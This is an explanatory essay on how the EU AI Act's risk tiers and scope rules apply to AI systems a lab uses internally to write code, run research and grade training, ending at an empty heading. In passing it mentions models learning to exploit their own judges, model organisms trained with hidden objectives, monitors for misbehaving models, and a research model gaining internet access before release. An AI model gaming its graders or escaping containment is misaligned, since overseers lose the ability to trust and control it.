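# How use-based risk tiers classify AI used to build and train other AI

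## What risk tiers sort, and what it means for AI to build AI

A use-based risk tier is a level of legal duty that a law assigns to an AI system according to what the system is for, regardless of its ability or who made it. The best-known law of this kind is the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and was amended in July 2026. The Act puts heavy duties on AI that screens job applicants, marks exams or helps to run a water supply. Its lists do not mention writing AI code, running AI research, or training and supervising other models. Yet AI systems now do much of that work inside the companies that develop them. Classifying one of those systems requires knowing both how the tiers sort and what the system does.

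### The four levels of the AI Act

The Act bans some practices outright, including social scoring. Nobody may sell or use an AI system that rates people on their general behaviour and lets the rating count against them in unrelated matters. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, added bans on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

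High-risk systems, such as tools that sift job applications, carry the heaviest duties short of a ban. The provider (whoever develops a system and sells it, or puts it to use, under their own name) must manage the system's risks, check the quality of its training data, keep documentation and logs, arrange for human oversight, and register it in an EU database. The system must also pass a conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements. A system can fall into this tier because it is a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. It can also do so because its purpose appears in Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas from education to border control. The duties do not apply yet, because the amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for products.

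Transparency duties come next. The provider of a customer-service chatbot must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine. These duties can apply alongside the high-risk ones, so the provider of a chatbot that interviews job candidates must meet both.

The Act imposes almost no duties on all other systems, such as spam filters. The European Commission, the EU's executive, places most AI systems at this level. Their providers and professional users must still take some steps to support AI literacy among their staff, though the 2026 amendments loosened this requirement.

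### Why the purpose decides

Article 3 of the Act, which Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reprints as amended to 27 July 2026, defines the intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". The evidence for that intention is the provider's instructions for use, sales material and technical documentation. Three products built on the same language model can therefore be treated differently because their purposes differ. A recruiter's tool that ranks applicants is high-risk, a shop's chatbot is subject to a transparency duty, and a program that sorts a company's e-mail is subject to almost no requirements.

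This way of sorting comes from the law on ordinary goods. Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, an introduction to the Act's text, calls the Act "a product safety legislation at heart". The drafters wrote it to fit the New Legislative Framework, the EU's common template for product rules. Under that template, the maker of a toy or a medical device states what the product is for, checks it against the requirements for that purpose, and may then sell it. The maker's duties depend on the product's purpose and apply from a particular moment. In the AI Act, that moment is when a system or model is placed on the market (first made available on the Union market in the course of business) or when a system is put into service (supplied in the Union for first use to a user, or for the provider's own use). A substantial change to the system or its purpose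 requires a new assessment.

Classifying AI by its intended use lets a company work out its duties before it sells anything, and a harmless use of a powerful technique brings few duties. The weakness is that the classification depends heavily on the provider's own description of that use. The Act partly allows for this by defining "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as intended purpose. The new ban on non-consensual sexual images goes further and shows that the legislature can look beyond the stated purpose when it chooses to. It covers systems sold for making such images, as well as systems that lack adequate safeguards and whose design makes such images a foreseeable and reproducible result.

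The Act also sorts some AI by ability rather than use. Alongside its four risk levels, it has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and go into many different products. The most capable of these form a class with systemic risk, and their providers have duties regardless of how the models are used. A model belongs to the class if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because ability is hard to measure, the Act uses computing power as a stand-in and presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic) belongs to the class. A provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. Compute is easy to count, but a developer that finds a more efficient way to train can get the same ability with less of it. A law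 could also sort by company, placing duties on every developer above a certain size or research budget, regardless of what it builds. The AI Act uses company size mainly to lighten the paperwork for small firms.

### How a model comes into being

To build a large language model, engineers first gather text, code and images, and filter out duplicates, junk and dangerous material. The model itself is a very large set of numbers called weights. During pretraining, it repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each batch so that later predictions are slightly better. This goes on for weeks or months on thousands of chips, and much of the human labour consists of keeping it running.

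In reinforcement learning, the next stage, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program. A person or software scores each attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Evaluation tests the trained model for ability and for dangerous or dishonest behaviour. Oversight continues throughout, with staff and software monitoring the training runs and the AI agents working in the lab for faults and misconduct.

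AI is now used in every stage of building AI. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop of researchers, forecasters and policy experts, some of them from the leading AI companies. It found that developers use language models as judges "at massive scale" to filter training data, carry out safety training and grade solutions. One company employee at the workshop was using internal tools to generate about a thousand new reinforcement learning environments, far more than he could have built alone. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes further uses of AI, including work on the low-level programs that make chips run efficiently, the discovery of new algorithms, and whole research projects from first idea to written paper.

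*When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, splits model-building into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run and what the results mean). In both, Claude was strong at reaching a goal that someone else had set. In one recurring test, Claude gets code that trains a small model and has to make the code run as fast as possible. Its average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

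Anthropic reported that large gaps remained in Claude's judgement when choosing goals, though it also saw improvement. It took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone off course and compared the researcher's next step with one Claude proposed. Claude's step was better in 64% of cases, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. These figures somewhat overstate Claude's judgement, because Anthropic had picked moments when the human chose badly, and another Claude model did the judging. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of 30 November 2026 described people as still setting research priorities and judging which ideas and results to pursue.

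### Automated research and recursive self-improvement

Three terms must be defined before any use can be classified. The broadest, AI development use, means using an AI system to write code for, do research on, train, evaluate or supervise other AI models. It includes an engineer accepting a single line of training code that an AI system suggested.

Automated AI research is AI development in which AI systems choose, run and interpret experiments with little human work. *ReSI* (2026), a paper on automating safety research, describes a cycle in which the system generates an idea, runs an experiment, analyses the result and uses it to guide the next round.

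Recursive self-improvement means AI systems designing and training their own more capable successors, which then do the same. The idea dates back to at least 1964, when I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing, wrote that the first machine smarter than any human would set off an "intelligence explosion". Later writers have used the phrase much more broadly. According to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), "self-improvement" can refer to a chatbot revising its own answer, a model training on text it generated, an agent rewriting its own code, or a system that conducts AI research. Most of these involve no recursion. *ReSI* cites a stricter test from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, under which each new version must be better than the last at improving its successor.

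*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop could also run through a whole research organisation of agents, people, automated tests and computers, rather than one program editing itself, provided that the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. It also warns that a growing share of AI labour does not by itself establish such a loop. Definitions of recursive self-improvement differ on how much human involvement they allow. For the AI Security Institute, the term usually means full automation with no human intervention needed, while *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* allows limited human direction so long as its degree and place are specified.

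On either reading, the public evidence shows less than full recursive self-improvement. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) reported an OpenAI employee's account that the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running experiments that humans directed. In June, Anthropic wrote of full recursive self-improvement, "We are not there yet".

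### Three systems inside one lab

The three example systems are a coding agent, a research agent and a training grader. They are invented, but each follows practices the companies have described. All three run inside a single lab, only its staff use them, and nobody outside receives them. The underlying model may be unreleased, since Toner and colleagues found that companies often use new models for AI research before releasing them.

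| | Coding agent | Research agent | Training grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | An engineer's request, the lab's code, logs from running jobs | A research question, a measure of success, earlier results, a compute budget | Another model's answers or action logs, and a scoring guide |
| Permissions | Edits code and runs it on the lab's computers; cannot merge a change without review | Starts and stops training experiments within its budget | Reads and scores; when used as a monitor, can also pause a run |
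| Outputs | Code for training and infrastructure | Findings, small trained models, proposed training methods | Scores that drive changes in the other model's weights; alerts |
| What a human decides | The goal, and whether to accept the change | The problem, the measure of success, and whether a method goes into a full-scale model | The scoring guide, which scores to spot-check, and how to respond to an alert |

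The coding agent has the closest counterpart in daily practice, at Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the code by the company's own count. When a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs there, an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else. Claude tested one setting after another, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix in about two hours, instead of the usual two to three days. A separate Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they go in, so the review is partly automated too. If the coding agent makes a mistake, the lab is most likely to suffer, through wasted computing time or a security hole that lets an outsider steal the model. A subtler bug, such as one that switches off a filter on the training data, would harm people who use the finished model months later and have never dealt with the coding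 agent.

The closest case to the research agent is an Anthropic project from April 2026. The company gave a group of Claude agents an open question in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and left them to propose hypotheses, test them and share findings. Results were measured by how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing. Humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. A research agent may thus deliver a convincing result that fails at full scale, and if the lab adopts the method anyway, the harm falls on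 whoever relies on the next model. A method that works too well creates a different risk. The model's abilities may exceed what the lab's tests and safeguards can handle, and people with no connection to the lab could be exposed to misuse.

The training grader has the narrowest permissions of the three. It may do nothing except read an answer and return a number. But in reinforcement learning the other model learns from that number, so a grader that rewards confident wrong answers will, over many thousands of attempts, produce a model that gives them. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* reports that training on self-generated material works where answers can be checked, as in code and mathematics, and degrades elsewhere. It also reports that models that reward themselves learn to exploit their own judges. Later users are again the people at risk. If the grader also serves as a monitor, a missed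 warning could leave the lab's staff unaware that a model in training is misbehaving.

The first step in classifying any of these systems is to determine whether the Act covers a system that never leaves the lab. The Act counts a provider's own use as putting a system into service, but it exempts some research and development. A system within scope must then be checked against the lists of high-risk uses. Whatever the outcome, the underlying model may be subject to separate duties under the EU rules for general-purpose models and US laws on the internal use of frontier models. The next steps are to examine the thresholds for AI research that companies have set for themselves and their disclosures about internal use. These steps should come before any judgment about how consequential this use of AI is and whether it should have its own legal category, and if so, what should trigger it and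 what duties it should impose.

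## Deciding whether the law reaches a system used only inside the lab

The AI Act grew out of product safety law, which mostly concerns things that companies sell. The coding agent, the research agent and the training grader are used only inside the company that built them. Whether the Act applies to them depends on Article 2, which sets its scope, and on several recitals, the numbered explanations that open an EU law. Recitals are not binding, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

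The test for whether the AI Act covers internal use has four steps. Article 2(1) lists whom the Act covers, and recital 97 deals with the model inside a system. Article 2(6) excludes some scientific research, and Article 2(8) excludes research and testing before release or first use. In *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2026) reviews these provisions and concludes that the Act covers most internal use, but still calls the matter an "open question" because the Act never expressly mentions internal use, as California's law on frontier AI does.

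Pistillo revised his commentary in May 2026, and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* reprints the article's 2024 wording. Anyone classifying a real system should check the text as amended in July 2026.

### A system for the lab's own use

Under Article 2(1)(a), the Act applies to providers that place AI systems on the market or put them into service in the Union, even if the provider is based elsewhere. Putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union".

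Pistillo argues from the Act's definitions that a lab puts a coding agent it developed into service when it gives its own engineers access. The lab is the agent's provider because it developed it. The definition of an AI system does not depend on whether people inside or outside the lab use it. The Act does not define "supply", but other EU product laws use the word to mean making something available, whether or not the supplier charges for it.

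This part of the argument is persuasive because the words "own use" plainly cover a bank that builds a credit-scoring tool for itself, and Article 2(1) does not treat an AI developer differently from a bank. Any special treatment for labs has to come from the research exclusions.

The meaning of "in the Union" is uncertain. A lab is using the coding agent in the Union if its engineers use it in a Dublin office, but use in a London or Zurich office would not count. The case is harder if the engineers all work in California and the agent runs in an Irish data centre, because the Act does not state whether use takes place where the person is or where the computers are. Pistillo notes that nobody yet knows how authorities will read the phrase. He still concludes that Article 2(1) is a "clear-cut rule", which is more than his analysis supports.

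The Act can also reach a lab through Article 2(1)(b), which covers deployers (people or bodies that use an AI system under their own authority) established or located in the Union, wherever the system comes from. A lab whose staff in Dublin use a coding agent built in California could be covered this way. A lab with its headquarters in Paris would be covered as both provider and deployer.

Pistillo also considers a broader argument, that giving staff access to a system places it on the market. The Act's definition of that term covers supply for use "in the course of a commercial activity", and a company's internal business is arguably commercial. He is right to doubt this reading, because it strains the ordinary meaning of "market" and would leave almost no difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service.

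### When only the output reaches the Union

Suppose nobody in the Union uses the research agent, but the lab sends the agent's findings to a team in Dublin. Article 2(1)(c) covers providers and deployers outside the Union if people use the system's output in the Union. Pistillo gives a nearly identical example, in which a foreign company automates AI research at home and shares the results with its European staff, who then use them.

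Recital 22 suggests a somewhat narrower test, since it refers to output "intended to be used in the Union". The drafters wanted to prevent companies from avoiding the Act by moving a system abroad. Their example is a European firm that hires a foreign one to run a high-risk system and send back the results. A research memo addressed to the Dublin team meets both the article and the recital. If an employee forwards to Dublin a memo that the lab meant only for California, the memo still meets the article's wording but may not meet the recital's.

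The training grader raises a different problem. The lab uses its scores inside a training run in California, and they affect European customers later, through the behaviour of the finished model. Counting those effects as use of the grader's output in the Union would bring nearly every tool that helps to build an exported AI product under the law. Recital 12 describes outputs as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, which fits the scores much better than it fits a model trained with them. Pistillo does not extend the argument to such effects either, as his example involves staff in Europe who use the research output directly.

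Whether the law reaches the coding agent depends on where its code runs. Code that runs only on a training cluster outside the Union does not bring the agent under the law. If the agent also writes software that the lab runs on European servers, that code is content used in the Union.

### When an internal model counts as placed on the market

The underlying model must be analysed separately from the system. Article 2(1)(a) applies to general-purpose models only when a provider places them on the market, and it does not mention putting a model into service. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Taken alone, these provisions would exclude an unreleased model however much the lab used it internally.

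Under Recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". Pistillo regards this as the most persuasive argument that the law reaches models used only inside the lab, because a model can do very little by itself. To run experiments, it needs access to code and computers, permission to use them, and software that connects it to both, and these additions make it a system.

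He also argues on practical grounds that if the Act excluded internal general-purpose models and the systems built on them, it would cover in-house systems built on weaker, specialised models but leave out the most capable ones. That would be odd for a risk-based law, although less so if the law had deliberately given model providers lighter duties than system providers.

The same recital also exempts a model outside the systemic-risk class from its duties when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect anyone's rights. General-purpose models with systemic risk remain subject to their duties in every case, and a leading lab's newest model will probably be one of them. In its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) says that a company places a model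 on the market if, for example, it uses the model in internal processes that are essential to what it supplies to outsiders or that affect people's rights in the Union.

Pistillo cites this example to support his argument, but he quotes it without the condition about essential processes and puts the exemption in a footnote. With that condition included, the example supports the weaker conclusion that only some internal uses count for models without systemic risk.

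For those models, much depends on what "essential" means. Under the Commission's wording, the process has to be essential, whether or not the company could carry it out without the model. This weakens the argument a lab could make that a coding agent is a convenience because engineers wrote training code by hand until recently and could do so again. Training is essential to providing a model, and a grader whose scores are used to train a commercial model is part of that process. A coding agent is in a similar position when it maintains the training code for that model or the software that serves the model to customers.

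The research agent is harder to classify. If it explores methods for a model two generations away, most of its findings may never reach a product, and a lab could fairly say nothing it sells depends on them. That argument weakens once the lab adopts one of the agent's methods for a model it plans to sell.

The exemption can also fail to apply when a use affects people's rights. If the model behind the coding agent also ranks applicants for jobs in the Dublin office, the lab cannot rely on the exemption for that use, even if it could have sold its products without ranking applicants this way.

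The rule about built-in models and the exemption both rest on recital 97. Pistillo rejects another recital for going beyond the articles, because recital 109 would excuse people who merely use a model for scientific research, whereas Article 2(6) also requires that the model was developed for that purpose. A lab could raise the same objection to recital 97, since Article 2(1)(a) does not extend "putting into service" to models. Pistillo answers that a recital may clarify an unclear term, and that "placed on the market" is unclear enough to need it. If so, the exemption and its limit to models without systemic risk deserve the same weight as the rule.

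Many internal systems run on a model that the lab already sells in the Union, so the question of whether the law reaches them does not arise. The Commission also treats everything a provider does to a model after its large pretraining run as development of the same model, so an internal version with extra training for AI research probably has the same legal status as the version on sale. The exemption matters most for an unreleased model that comes from a new pretraining run and falls short of the systemic-risk class.

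The European Commission's *General FAQ* repeats the condition about essential processes and explains that the Commission's guidelines are not legally binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission will still base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a lab that departs from them should be ready to defend its reasons.

### The exclusion for scientific research

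A system that meets Article 2(1) may still be exempt under Article 2(6). The Act does not apply to AI systems or models, or to their output, if scientific research and development was the "sole purpose" for which someone built them and put them into service.

Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis (2026), in *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions*, split the exemption for scientific research into two conditions. The developer must have built the system only for scientific research, and the user must put it into service only for that purpose. A university meets both if it builds a tool to analyse cancer images in its laboratory and never uses it on patients. If it instead buys a company's diagnostic system and uses it only for research, the first condition is not met, because the company built the system for something else. They consider the law unclear where developers start on a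 clinical product but finish it purely as a research tool.

Many internal systems at a lab fail the first condition. A coding agent that the lab also sells to software companies has a commercial purpose from the start, and using it on research code does not change that. Under recital 25, any other system used for research remains subject to the Act, even if it is used for nothing else.

The Act does not define scientific research. Recital 25 contrasts it with "product-oriented research", which the Act exempts only until the resulting system or model is placed on the market or put into service. Pistillo looks for the boundary in REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes a similar distinction. REACH treats work as scientific research if it takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than one tonne of a substance a year. It puts work related to product development, such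 as scaling up production in a pilot plant, in a separate category.

Pistillo takes two criteria from this, scale and purpose. Scientific AI research would be small and contained, and would not aim to improve the company's models, products or training methods. His examples include research into how a model's internal computations work, and "model organisms", which are models researchers deliberately train to have a flaw, such as a hidden objective, so they can study it. He does not count reinforcement learning that patches weaknesses in current systems, or work to use the lab's chips more efficiently, as scientific research.

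By these criteria, the training grader falls outside the exclusion when it scores a model that the lab means to sell. So does the coding agent, which writes infrastructure code for whatever the lab is building. The exclusion probably applies to the research agent if the lab built it to study flawed model organisms and uses it for nothing else. It no longer applies if the lab also uses the agent to look for cheaper ways to train the next commercial model.

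Whether a company's research counts as scientific under Article 2(6) depends on why the lab built the system and what the lab uses it for. Job titles and departments do not matter, although a common mistake is to treat all research by a company as scientific because scientists do it or because it takes place in a research department. A project brief that lists lower training costs for the next release as a goal is evidence of a product purpose, whatever the team is called.

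A research agent is often a special-purpose system built around a general-purpose model, so the lab may have made the system, but not the model, solely for science. Article 2(6) refers to "AI systems or AI models", and Pistillo thinks the "or" could mean that the law excludes the system but still covers the model, though he leaves the point open. A lab that relies on the exclusion should therefore assess the two separately.

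### The case for a wider research exclusion

Michèle Finck, who holds a chair in law and AI at the University of Tübingen, argues that the AI Act's research provisions are ambiguous and hard to apply, so researchers cannot tell when their work falls within the Act. She thinks the exemption may not protect research as legislators intended, and she wants clearer guidance. Kostov (2026) objects to the words "sole purpose", which separate pure science from more product-oriented work and can make even a full exclusion look insufficient. Wernick and Meding (2025), in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, warn that the Act's duties could apply to AI researchers more often than they expect.

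A lab could build a serious argument on these concerns. Recital 25 begins with a commitment to respect freedom of science and not undermine research and development. EU data protection law describes scientific research broadly enough to include technological development and applied and privately funded work. Science can also be done on a large scale. Pistillo himself cites the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, where about 3,000 people signed the paper announcing the Higgs boson. Limits that suit a toxic chemical may not suit AI research, where an important experiment can need thousands of chips.

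Purpose is also a hard criterion to apply. An agent may discover a general way for models to learn, and the lab may later build its next model around it. Meszaros and colleagues point out that even honest researchers often cannot predict which of their results will have commercial value. They ask whether a model retroactively loses its exemption when a result turns out to have such value, which the Act does not specify.

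The lab could also argue that the Act applies only to released systems. The European Commission tells the public that research, development and prototyping before a system or model "is released on the market" are not subject to the Act. Bizzaro and Napolitano (2025) similarly describe placing a product on the market as making it available commercially, and mention products that a company sells, licenses or passes to external users. On that view, a system used only inside the lab is still in development.

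The release argument is the weaker of the two because the Commission's page also describes the Act as applying to those who put a system into service or use it in the EU, and the article itself includes a provider's own use. The argument about the breadth of science is stronger, particularly for exploratory work with no product in view. But anyone making it still has to explain why the drafters separated product-oriented research from scientific research, and why they kept other systems used for research within the Act. Kostov also assumes that the text draws this line, so the objection is a better reason to amend the exclusion than to interpret it as if the line weren't there.

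Most plausibly, Pistillo is right about agents that work on a lab's commercial models, while it remains unsettled whether the Act covers agents doing open-ended research. Meszaros and colleagues identify a drawback of reading the research exemption generously. If a company can avoid the Act by labelling a commercial project as research, the companies with the most to gain will use the label most freely.

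### Research and testing before first use

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a system or model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. A company can build a commercial product for years under this exclusion, and the Act begins to apply when the company releases the product or starts to use it. The exclusion does not cover tests in real-world conditions.

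A lab might try to use this provision for all three example systems. Each helps to develop a model that has not yet reached the market, so its work could look like "development activity" on that model. Pistillo argues that the provision covers the work of making a tool and stops applying when people begin to use the tool, even to make something else. Recital 25 supports this reading because it keeps systems used for research within the Act unless their sole purpose is scientific.

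Article 2(8) applies when engineers test whether the research agent can design a sound experiment. When they rely on the agent to run experiments for the next model, it is in use, even if it does nothing but run experiments, because those experiments are not tests of the agent itself.

In practice the change from testing to use can be gradual. Pistillo quotes Anthropic's account of how, late in the training of Claude Opus 4.6, it deployed several versions for "provisional internal use and evaluation", with more and more staff taking them up. It is hard to pick the day on which testing ended. Meszaros and colleagues describe putting into service as the first use of a system for its intended purpose, which at least tells a lab what to look for:

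- The coding agent is still in testing while engineers have it repair old bugs in a copy of the code. It is in use once they accept its changes into the code that runs live training jobs.
- The training grader is still in testing while staff compare its scores with human scores on stored answers. It is in use once its scores change the weights of a model that the lab intends to deploy.

The exception for real-world testing was written for other settings. Meszaros and colleagues conclude that running an AI system that listens in a hospital room may count as real-world testing even if the system shows doctors no results. A grader that monitors a live training run without affecting it seems similar. But real-world testing means testing outside a laboratory, and the grader normally runs inside an AI lab. The Act also does not specify whether a company's production computers still count as a "laboratory"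 in this sense.

Harm can occur before the exclusion ends, as in OpenAI's 2026 containment incident, when a research model gained limited internet access before release. For the most capable models, the Commission narrows the gap by counting the lifecycle from the start of the large pretraining run and expecting the provider to assess systemic risks from then on. It is less clear how this fits with Article 2(8). According to a document accompanying the Code of Practice, the EU's voluntary compliance guide for model providers, the Commission's AI Office was to explain how the duties apply during development. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's note on the guidelines, found no significant explanation in them.

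### The result for the three example systems

Suppose the lab is based in California and has engineers in Dublin. All three systems run on an unreleased model from a new pretraining run. The table gives the likely answer at each step under Pistillo's reading of Article 2, with the Commission's condition about essential processes applied to the model. That condition matters only if the model falls outside the systemic-risk class. The exemption for internal processes does not cover a model in that class, and the model counts as placed on the market once the lab puts any of the three systems into service in the Union.

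| | Coding agent | Research agent | Training grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Article 2(1) cover the system? | Yes, if the Dublin engineers use it | Yes, if the Dublin engineers run it or receive its findings | Yes, if the Dublin engineers run it; doubtful if only the finished model reaches the Union |
| Does a model without systemic risk count as placed on the market? | Probably, if the code supports a product for customers | Unsettled while the findings feed no product | Probably, if it scores a model meant for sale |
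| Does the scientific exclusion apply? | No | Only if the lab built it for science and uses it for nothing else | No, unless the lab built it solely to grade models for scientific study |
| When does the testing exclusion end? | When its code enters live work | When researchers rely on its results | When its scores shape a model that the lab will deploy |
| Which fact matters most? | Where the engineers work and where the code runs | Whether it has a second, commercial purpose | Which model it grades |

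A lab should record these facts when it first puts a system to use, and review them when they change. Opening an office in the Union could bring the coding agent within the Act even if the agent itself stays the same. A research agent built purely for science could lose its exclusion as soon as a product team uses it.

A system can be in scope without being high-risk, though people often confuse the two. Article 2 determines only whether the Act applies, and the risk tier depends on the system's intended purpose. If Article 2(1) covers the coding agent, the lab does not automatically have to register it and put it through a conformity assessment. If the high-risk lists do not include the agent's purpose and no transparency duty applies, the lab has little to comply with beyond the AI literacy requirement.

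Whether the Act covers the model therefore matters more in practice than whether it covers the system, because the duties for a model with systemic risk do not depend on how it is used. A lab that wrongly decides its coding agent is outside the Act may miss very few duties, but if it makes the same mistake about the unreleased model behind the agent, it could fail to assess and reduce systemic risks as the law requires.

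## Checking the system against the lists of high-risk uses

A system covered by the AI Act is high-risk only if it qualifies under Article 6. It can qualify in two ways, through regulated products or through the uses named in Annex III, and a lab has to rule out both. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July 2026 law amending the Act, changed the test for regulated products.

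The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) is the most detailed guide to Article 6. The Commission released the draft for consultation on 19 May, before the amendments became law, and even the final guidelines will not be binding. In *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), the law firm Jones Day nevertheless expects them to become a benchmark for market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that enforce product rules.

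### The two routes to high-risk status

Under Article 6(1), a regulated product or its safety component is high-risk only if the product must undergo a conformity assessment by an outside body. Annex I lists the EU safety laws that determine which products are covered.

The Omnibus redefined a safety component as a part of a product or AI system whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or whose failure endangers them. A new Article 6(1a) excludes systems that serve only non-safety purposes such as convenience, performance optimisation or quality control, but Article 6(1b) includes them again if their failure would endanger health and safety. The compromise text in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) justifies the change on the grounds that the old definition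 was unclear and risked covering too much.

A training grader that can pause a run when a language model misbehaves would not be high-risk under Article 6(1), even if it looks like a safety component of an AI system. The model it monitors would also have to be a product under Annex I, or part of one, and a language model in training is neither.

Article 6(2) covers the uses in Annex III. The annex's eight areas are only headings, and the European Commission treats the specific uses listed under them as exhaustive. Human involvement does not affect whether a use is on the list, so the lab's rule that an engineer must approve the coding agent's changes makes no difference at this step.

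The high-risk duties begin to apply on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for products. A system already in service by then is subject to them only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. This exemption may not last long for a lab that regularly replaces the model behind its agents.

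### The exception for narrow and preparatory tasks

Article 6(3) lets a provider take a system out of the high-risk class even though its purpose is on the list. The system must meet one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
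- It prepares for an assessment that Annex III covers.

The provider judges for itself whether its system qualifies for the exception, and the European Commission wants the conditions read narrowly. Software that sorts school applications by the grade applied for performs a narrow procedural task, but software that scores documents or labels them "useful" or "less useful" does not, because those scores and labels are value judgements that can affect the decision. A system never qualifies if it profiles people, which means processing personal data automatically to evaluate such things as their reliability or performance at work.

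By this standard, the training grader would fail the test for a narrow procedural task, since scoring is all it does. But it needs the exception only if its purpose is on the list. The same is true of the coding agent, and a lab that describes it as "exempt under Article 6(3)" has misread the article.

A provider that relies on the exception must still register its system, although the Omnibus shortened the entry. A tool that files the details of job applicants' CVs in a database therefore leaves a public record. An agent that rewrites a lab's training code doesn't need the exception, because its use was never on the list, so it leaves no such record.

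### The three systems against the eight areas

The table applies Annex III to the three systems as the lab uses them, with no additional functions. The second column summarises the main uses in each area.

| Area | Uses on the list | Coding agent | Research agent | Training grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Remote identification, sorting people by biometric data, emotion recognition | No | No | No; it scores a model's answers |
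| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic, and water, gas, heating or electricity supply | No; maintaining training code is not a physical safety function | No | No; it guards against a model's behaviour, not physical damage |
| Education | Admissions, evaluation of learning, assignment to a level, monitoring of tests | No | No | No; the learner is a model |
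| Employment | Recruitment, terms of work, promotion and dismissal, some task allocation, monitoring of workers | No; it handles code | No; it plans experiments, not careers | No; it rates no workers |
| Essential services | Public benefits, credit scores, life and health insurance, emergency calls | No | No | No |
| Law enforcement | Risk assessments of people, lie detection, reliability of evidence, profiling | No | No | No; testing a model for lies is not a police polygraph |
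| Migration and borders | Lie detection, risk assessments, visa and asylum applications, identification | No | No | No |
| Justice and democracy | Assistance to courts, influence on elections | No | No | No |

All 24 answers are "no", but the wording of the education entry comes close to describing the training grader. The grader evaluates what a learner has learned, and its scores steer what the learner learns next. A system that did this in a school would be high-risk. The entry does not cover the grader because the area concerns people in education and vocational training.

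The answers can change when a lab gives a system another job, as in the three cases that follow.

### Assigning work to staff and rating it

Annex III lists systems that allocate tasks on the basis of workers' behaviour or personal traits, and systems that monitor or evaluate their performance. Suppose the lab's coding agent assigns bugs to engineers and gives the most important ones to those who closed their earlier tickets fastest. The European Commission's *Employment* page describes a closely similar case, in which a law firm's system combines associates' billing hours, turnaround times and responsiveness to e-mail into a score, then uses it to distribute client matters. The Commission counts this as a listed use because it affects both present working conditions and long-term careers, as the coding agent's assignments would for engineers.

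Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system is not high-risk merely because it assigns work by availability, by a required qualification such as a forklift permit, or by distance from the job. An agent that sends each bug to whoever is on call is therefore not high-risk. An agent that sends it to whoever last edited the file is harder to classify. It would use a record of the engineer's work, but only to find someone who knows the code, which seems closer to checking a qualification than to scoring behaviour.

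Whether an AI system that rates staff is high-risk depends largely on who receives the ratings. An automated reviewer that points out a mistake only to the engineer who made it supports that engineer, and the Commission would not class it as high-risk if its design puts no pressure on the engineer to produce more. If the reviewer also sends managers a monthly count of each engineer's mistakes, it is evaluating performance, and the lab could not use the Article 6(3) exemption because rating named people's work is profiling. Software that monitors staff accounts solely to protect company assets, such as a model's weights, is not covered by the employment entry.

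The training grader could become high-risk in the same way. Labs pay people to score training examples, and the grader could compare their scores with its own and report the least accurate scorers. The entry covers freelancers as well as employees.

The lab could keep the coding agent out of the high-risk class by moving the ratings into a separate tool. Splitting them in name only would not be enough, because the European Commission treats linked components as a single system if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. But it excludes functions from that system if they are separable and contribute nothing to the high-risk purpose. The rating tool would then be high-risk, and the coding agent could keep writing training code with no new duties.

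### Safety components in a data centre

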